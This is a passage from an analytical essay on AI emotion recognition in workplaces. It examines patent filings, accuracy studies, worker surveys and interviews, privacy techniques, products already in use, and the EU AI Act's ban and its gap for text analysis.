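A wrong emotion estimate looks like a right one, and a manager has no direct way to check what the worker felt. When other workplace tools fail, someone usually notices that staff have stopped using them or that nobody maintains them, and managers can take this into account. Only six filings describe showing the user a measure of confidence or a probability. (The output table lists five under probability; the sixth presumably expresses confidence in some other way.) Boyd and Andalibi conclude that managers, clinicians or police would trust false estimates too much, and workers could be fired or even arrested over feelings they never had.

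Boyd and Andalibi point out that even 97% accuracy means three failures in every hundred estimates, which could be thousands a day in a large company. The error rate among the people the system flags can be much higher. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system takes 10,000 readings, 1% of them from people who are truly angry, and is right 97% of the time about both angry and calm people. It correctly flags 97 of the 100 angry readings, but it also wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,900, which is 297. About three in four of the 394 flags are therefore false.

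The result depends on how rare the emotion is. If 10% of the readings came from angry people, the same system would produce 970 correct flags and 270 false ones, so only about one flag in five would be false. If one person in 10,000 had criminal intent, it would probably flag that person, but also about 300 innocent people. The proposed systems that would alert security staff or police therefore need to be far more accurate than those that would suggest a break.

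An employer could wait for repeated flags before acting, which would filter out many random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose the system flagged calm people as angry 6% of the time in one group and 3% in everyone else. Members of that group would collect 691 flags per 10,000 readings instead of 394, without being any angrier. Boyd and Andalibi worry that a manager who sees the system work well for most of the staff will trust it for everyone and conclude that Black employees are angry more often.

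Boyd and Andalibi argue that the more diverse training data that might reduce this gap is hard to get. Some emotions are rare at work, human labellers have their own biases, and collecting more data from minority groups can mean watching them more closely. They want developers to establish first that the system is valid and appropriate, and then to ask whether those groups would benefit on their own terms.

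The concern about surveillance doesn't rule out data from paid volunteers, and better data could make error rates more equal. But the objection about validity still applies, because even perfectly diverse data would contain the labellers' mistakes about what people feel. Showing confidence scores would only solve part of the problem for the same reason, since a program can predict with high confidence how people would label a face and still be wrong about the feeling.

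### How many inventors claim to read hidden feelings?

Boyd and Andalibi write that all but one of the filings claim to reveal "true, internal emotions that a human evaluator could not perceive". The exception is the filing whose inventors ask writers to label their own text. Yet the table of outputs lists "experienced emotion" for only two filings.

The generalisation depends on how Boyd and Andalibi interpret ordinary words. Most inventors say that their system detects "emotion". When they add no qualification, Boyd and Andalibi take them to mean what the person feels. That is reasonable, because an employer would probably read it the same way. But the inventors aren't necessarily claiming to detect what a human observer could not. Someone who promises to detect anger in a phone call may only mean the anger that any listener would hear. Terms such as "tone" and "sentiment" can describe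 a message without describing its author's feelings.

Elsewhere, Boyd and Andalibi write, more accurately, that applicants tend either to confuse outward and internal states or to claim to measure one through the other. Their privacy argument is strongest against applicants who make that claim, such as those who would look for concealed emotions in facial blood flow, and much weaker against software that suggests a friendlier tone for an email. The arguments about emotional labour and invisible failure don't depend on the generalisation, since a system that only scores expressions can still add work and make mistakes.

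### What Boyd and Andalibi recommend

Boyd and Andalibi remind designers that they can choose not to build emotion recognition for high-stakes settings such as work. They say designers who go ahead should train both the users and the people affected, draw attention to uncertainty and possible failures, and let workers view, explain or edit the data about themselves. This last proposal is in tension with their argument about opt-outs, because a right to edit would help only if employers couldn't punish workers for using it.

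Boyd and Andalibi say employers should settle questions of validity, accuracy and bias, decide how they will protect privacy and autonomy, and plan for failures. They also want anyone evaluating a system to weigh its claimed benefits against the extra emotional labour. They ask regulators to protect workers and job candidates, and to consider more than facial data so that employers don't switch to voices or messages instead.

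Boyd and Andalibi propose that the US Patent and Trademark Office treat validity as part of usefulness. They want the office to encourage applicants to address whether the data can support the inference, and to see more public participation in patent decisions. Karizat and colleagues also suggest strengthening the office's criteria, and raise the possibility of making ethical speculation part of formal patent review.

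Andalibi later made the proposal more specific in *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), an article in the magazine *Interactions*. Applicants would have to provide evidence of how they had evaluated their technology, in which populations, and with what results. The patent office would regulate these audits and request them before deployment, following the approach of the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews new drugs before companies can sell them.

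The requirement for evidence would improve some filings. Inventors who say that blood flow in the face reveals hidden emotions would have to show that it does so in people of different skin colours. But applicants often file before they have a product to test, and some might keep their designs secret rather than patent them, which would leave researchers with fewer documents to study.

A more basic problem with the audits is that a company refused a patent could still sell its software, and so could its competitors. The FDA can keep an unproven drug off the market, but the patent office has no such power over products, so mandatory audits before deployment would need a different regulator or a new law.

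## Where the two sides disagree, and the evidence

The inventors' case assumes that the software reads emotions accurately enough for whatever an employer does with the readings, and that employers will use them well. Boyd and Andalibi doubt both assumptions. Patent filings can't settle either one, so the evidence has to come from tests of the software, from workers, and from the products that employers have adopted.

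### Can software tell what workers feel?

Kaur and colleagues tested this at a large technology company. Fifteen employees, most of them in research jobs, each spent one working day with a webcam on top of their monitor. Software estimated the probability of seven emotions from their faces and logged their typing, mouse use and distance from the screen. Participants wrote in a diary how they felt about every half hour. The researchers sorted both the diary entries and the software's estimates into positive, negative and neutral, so that "irritated" in the diary would match "anger" from the software. They could compare the two at 215 points.

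How well the software did depended heavily on the yardstick:

| Software output | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expression labels | Labels from crowd workers | About 87% |
| Expression labels and activity log | Participants' own judgement the next day | 85% |
| Strongest emotion | Diary | 35.4% |
| Emotions above the person's usual level | Diary | 36.3% |
| The same, adjusted for computer activity | Diary | 58.6% |

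Guessing at random between positive, negative and neutral would match the diary about a third of the time, so the unadjusted software did barely better than chance. Yet it had scored about 87% against human labellers. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 87% figure, and an employer could easily take it to mean that the software accurately detects how staff feel.

The follow-up interviews suggest why the figures differ so much. The software recorded one participant's yawns as surprise. It recorded another participant, who is short and has to look up at the screen, as angry for much of the day. It had detected real facial movements but misread the emotion. Participants still judged most of its output accurate when they saw it next to their diaries. Kaur and colleagues warn that many had expected very little of the software and may have judged it generously because it did better than that.

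Agreement improved to 58.6% when the researchers changed negative and neutral readings to positive whenever someone was typing a lot and leaning in. They did this because many people look stern when they concentrate. After the change, the software confused positive with negative at only 15 of the 215 points, and most of the remaining errors involved neutral moods. This is encouraging for the inventors, but the researchers devised the rule after interviewing the same 15 people, so it might do worse on others. The rule also depends on busy people being content, which would be a poor assumption in a call centre. When the researchers applied it to the strongest emotion instead, agreement fell to 30.2%.

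The study is small, covers one day in one kind of job, and tests only a face-reading tool. Some of the disagreement may also come from the comparison, because participants described a whole interval while the researchers used the software's readings from the last five minutes of that interval. Diaries are also an imperfect record of feelings. People probably fill them in most honestly when nothing depends on their answers, which is another reason an employer couldn't easily repeat this check on its own staff.

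The technology has also changed since 2022. Multimodal language models can take in images, sound and text together, so they could use context that the older software lacked. A model that knew someone had been awake all night would have a better chance of recognising a yawn. The 35.4% figure therefore applies to one older tool and should not be treated as a limit on what software can do. However, a newer model's higher score on labelled faces or recordings would show only that it agrees better with the labellers. To show that it can tell what workers feel, someone has to compare its estimates with what workers report during ordinary work.

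Some developers do make this kind of comparison. According to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, the company Zenus trained its camera system on labelled faces, but its checks included live tests in which people reported how they felt. That is the right sort of test, although a company's own test is weaker evidence than an independent one. People who have agreed to a test may also behave differently from an agent near the end of a shift.

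Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) reports that AI can now read emotion and intent in workplace chat. A language model can recognise that a message sounds angry, but this doesn't establish that the sender is angry, since they may only be writing bluntly before a deadline.

A match of 58.6% might be good enough for a private prompt to take a break, but it is far too low for deciding whom to promote. The evidence from Kaur and colleagues supports Boyd and Andalibi's objection to inventors who treat estimates as fact. But it also weakens their privacy argument against this particular tool, since software that barely beats chance reveals little about anyone's hidden feelings.

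### Would accurate readings remove the harm?

If the software did become accurate, the better wellbeing that the inventors promise would depend on employers using what they learned to help workers. Boyd and Andalibi's remaining objections would depend on workers being worse off for having an employer know their feelings, or for having to manage those feelings for a machine. Andalibi and colleagues have published two studies that asked workers and other adults about this.

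In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 US adults. Of these adults, 289 were in a sample matched to the population by age, sex and race, and the other 106 were in an extra sample of people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness. All participants first rated 28 short scenarios in which an employer would detect their emotions from speech and writing or from images, for purposes such as diagnosing mental illness early. They then described in their own words any benefits and risks they saw. The paper reports only these written answers.

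About 32% of participants saw no benefit to themselves, while 30.6% thought the software might help employers notice who needed support. Smaller groups mentioned earlier diagnosis of health conditions (15.9%), better management of performance and workload (15.4%) or safety (10.9%). However, 50.9% raised concerns about privacy, 36% about inaccurate readings, and 33.4% about unfair decisions on jobs, pay or promotion. One person expected to "fake a smile". Another, who is disabled, expected to use a lot of energy hiding natural behaviour, even when alone in the office, and to get less done as a result.

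Corvite and colleagues argue that greater accuracy could make some of these harms worse. The answers partly support this, because many people objected to the employer having the information at all. But people often raised several concerns at once, and nobody asked them to suppose that the software was perfect. The study therefore doesn't show how many of those who worried about privacy would feel differently about a system that made no mistakes.

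The percentages count only people who thought to mention something, so the 7.6% who said they would change their behaviour are not an estimate of how many would. Corvite and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages for benefits may be inflated, since the scenarios had just suggested those benefits. Participants were also only imagining the software, so their answers are a limited guide to how they would react after a year of working with it.

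In *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) provide more direct evidence of workers' experience. They interviewed 15 US workers for about 90 minutes each between June and October 2021. Six knew that their employer used emotion recognition on them: three customer service representatives, a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate. The researchers asked the other nine to imagine that the existing monitoring at their work could also detect emotions.

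Some of the six described what Boyd and Andalibi had predicted from the patents. During calls, one customer service representative received prompts to smile more. The software analysed the teacher's voice and face during remote lessons, and she learned to control both to hide her disagreement with the lesson plans. Her employer used the results to coach teachers, and warned that those who didn't express themselves properly might not be rehired. In a call centre that tracked staff by camera, workers had to sign a consent form to keep their jobs, and one worker who objected left.

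The healthcare aide gave the account most relevant to accuracy. The software had flagged a colleague's negative emotions, and the employer complained that she wasn't warm enough with patients. The colleague was pregnant and had told nobody at work, but felt forced to reveal it to explain herself. The employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. If the aide's account is right, the software may well have been correct that the colleague felt bad. The employer's use of that information harmed her, and a more accurate system would not have protected her.

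This is one person's account of what happened to someone else, though, and the researchers didn't hear from the employer. They also relied on participants to say whether their employers used such software, and workers can't always tell what a monitoring system does. Fifteen interviews can show that a harm is plausible and how it might come about, but not how common it is or how much of the stress comes from emotion recognition rather than from being watched in general. If a call-centre company introduced the software in some offices before others, an independent researcher could help answer these questions by measuring stress and turnover in both groups.

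In *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*, Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025) reviewed 62 papers from 2019 to 2024 that tried to solve the privacy problem through engineering. The researchers treated the input data as sensitive in 39 of the papers, but considered the nature of the output, an estimate of someone's emotion, in only six. The most common remedy for exposed data was federated learning, in which a model learns on each person's device so that the raw recordings never have to leave it. Other researchers encrypted the data or altered it to hide the person's identity.

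These methods can protect an agent's recordings from a hacker, but they don't hide the agent's score from a supervisor who is meant to see it. In two of the 62 papers, researchers instead altered speech or facial images so that software could no longer infer emotions from them, which protects the person but also prevents the system from serving its purpose. Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that purely technical solutions may not be realistic. That seems right for systems that report on individuals to their employer, but the design still matters. In one paper they reviewed, researchers measured engagement across a whole classroom without tracking individual students or teachers, and a workplace system could similarly report only on large teams.

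Workers might also benefit from systems that they control, though the evidence cited here is opinion rather than measurement. Most participants in the study by Kaur and colleagues said they would like such software for tracking their own moods and work habits, provided their employer couldn't see the data. One of the workers whom Roemmich and colleagues interviewed, a team lead at a factory with dangerous machinery, thought detecting fatigue could prevent accidents, though she feared the software would misread her face.

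There is also little evidence that employers gain. Daniel Ravid of the University of New Mexico told Scientific American that there is "very little evidence" that introducing monitoring in itself raises productivity or performance. The Daily Upside cites an American Psychological Association study in which 56% of monitored workers felt tense and stressed at work. Both points concern monitoring in general, and people in stressful jobs may be monitored more. Still, anyone who claims that emotion recognition improves wellbeing has to show that its benefits outweigh any stress the monitoring causes.

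### Did the imagined uses arrive?

Boyd and Andalibi didn't predict which inventions would reach the market. But their study would matter less if inventors dropped these ideas soon after the search in December 2020.

Companies kept filing patent applications. Patent Leaderboard's *Yurii Monastyrshyn*, a list of one inventor's patents, dates Snap's call-centre patent to 3 December 2019. The application that The Daily Upside reported in 2024 has the same title, and its passage about layoffs and promotions uses the same words that Boyd and Andalibi quote from the earlier patent. It is therefore probably a continuation, an application that reuses an earlier description to seek new claims. If so, it shows that Snap was willing to pay to extend its protection, but not that it had a new idea or was building a product.

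According to Smith (2026), in *Emotion Recognition at Work Is Now Illegal in the EU*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that four larger companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, all hold patent filings for technology meant to detect how a worker feels. Other coverage of these companies' patents is more mixed. The Daily Upside had described emotion-related filings by Amazon for smart speakers and by Nvidia for animation. The clearest workplace example was from Microsoft, which sought to patent a way of tracking employees' emotions through their messages and emails.

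A Meta application published in July 2026 also has little to do with managing staff. eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026) describes a device that would estimate its wearer's emotional state from speech, laughter, sighs and daily activities. According to 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions*, the stated aim is to tailor workouts to the wearer's mood. These may not be the filings the Financial Times was referring to. An employer could also adopt a consumer device, as Boyd and Andalibi warned. But a company's interest in emotion recognition is not evidence that it plans to sell the technology to employers.

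Products are better evidence than patents, and some are close to what the inventors imagined. The software vendor Effects SDK, in *Emotion Recognition (Facial Sentiment Analysis / Engagement Signals)*, offers to find moments of tension or confusion in video calls for coaching and quality checks, and to show how the mood changes over a meeting. Roemmich and colleagues found in interviews that some employers were already using such tools in 2021. InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026) reports that lorries carry cameras with Visage Technologies software that looks for signs of fatigue or inattention in the driver's face.

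It is much harder to say how many employers use emotion recognition. The Irish Times cites an estimate from the consulting firm Gartner that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor employees in some form. That includes tracking locations, logging keystrokes and analysing messages, so the share that infers emotions could be far smaller. The newspaper also quotes Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University. He thinks remote work during the pandemic has made people more used to being watched and closer to accepting emotion monitoring. But InternetUA cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about 70% of respondents opposed emotion recognition at work.

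Some workplace tools monitor how employees speak without recognising emotions. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes Patty, a chatbot in Burger King headsets that tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you". Patty doesn't need to infer what anyone feels, so the objections about misread emotions and exposed feelings don't apply. The objection about emotional labour partly applies, since cashiers have to perform politeness for a machine as well as for the customer. According to the article, employers can also monitor the tone and pitch of conversations with customers. Measuring pitch isn't emotion recognition either, unless the software uses it to infer a feeling, such as by labelling a high-pitched voice "stressed".

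Employers therefore already use the milder applications, mainly coaching, call monitoring and driver alarms, and in a few reported cases the results have affected people's jobs. None of these examples involves the more extreme ideas in the patents, such as alerting the police to someone's mood.

### What the law forbids

The European Union has gone furthest in restricting this technology. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

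In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority asked for views on how to interpret the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, responded with *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024). The European Commission published its own guidelines in February 2025. They treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so the ban protects job candidates as well as employees. They also interpret the safety exception narrowly, so an employer can't use it to justify monitoring everyone's stress. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover drowsiness alarms in lorries.

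The largest gap in the EU ban concerns text. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces, voices and the rhythm of someone's typing, so the Commission's guidelines exclude software that analyses only the content of what people write. Text is the most common input in the corpus. Many of the filings combine it with other data that the ban would cover, but a system that scored only emails would fall outside it. Snap's video system for call centres would be illegal in the EU, while Microsoft's idea of tracking emotions through messages and emails might not be. Boyd and Andalibi warned that rules about faces alone would push employers towards voices or messages. The EU ban covers voices but not the content of messages, which language models have made much easier to analyse.

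The United States has an older precedent in the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. As Roemmich and colleagues recount, it stopped most private employers from using lie detectors, another technology said to reveal what workers were hiding. For newer kinds of monitoring, Kim, a writer for Tech Brew, notes that few rules even require employers to tell staff how they are being observed. An American law on emotion recognition would have to cover written messages as well as faces and voices to apply to most of the designs in the corpus. It would also have to protect applicants to apply to the 11 filings on job interviews.
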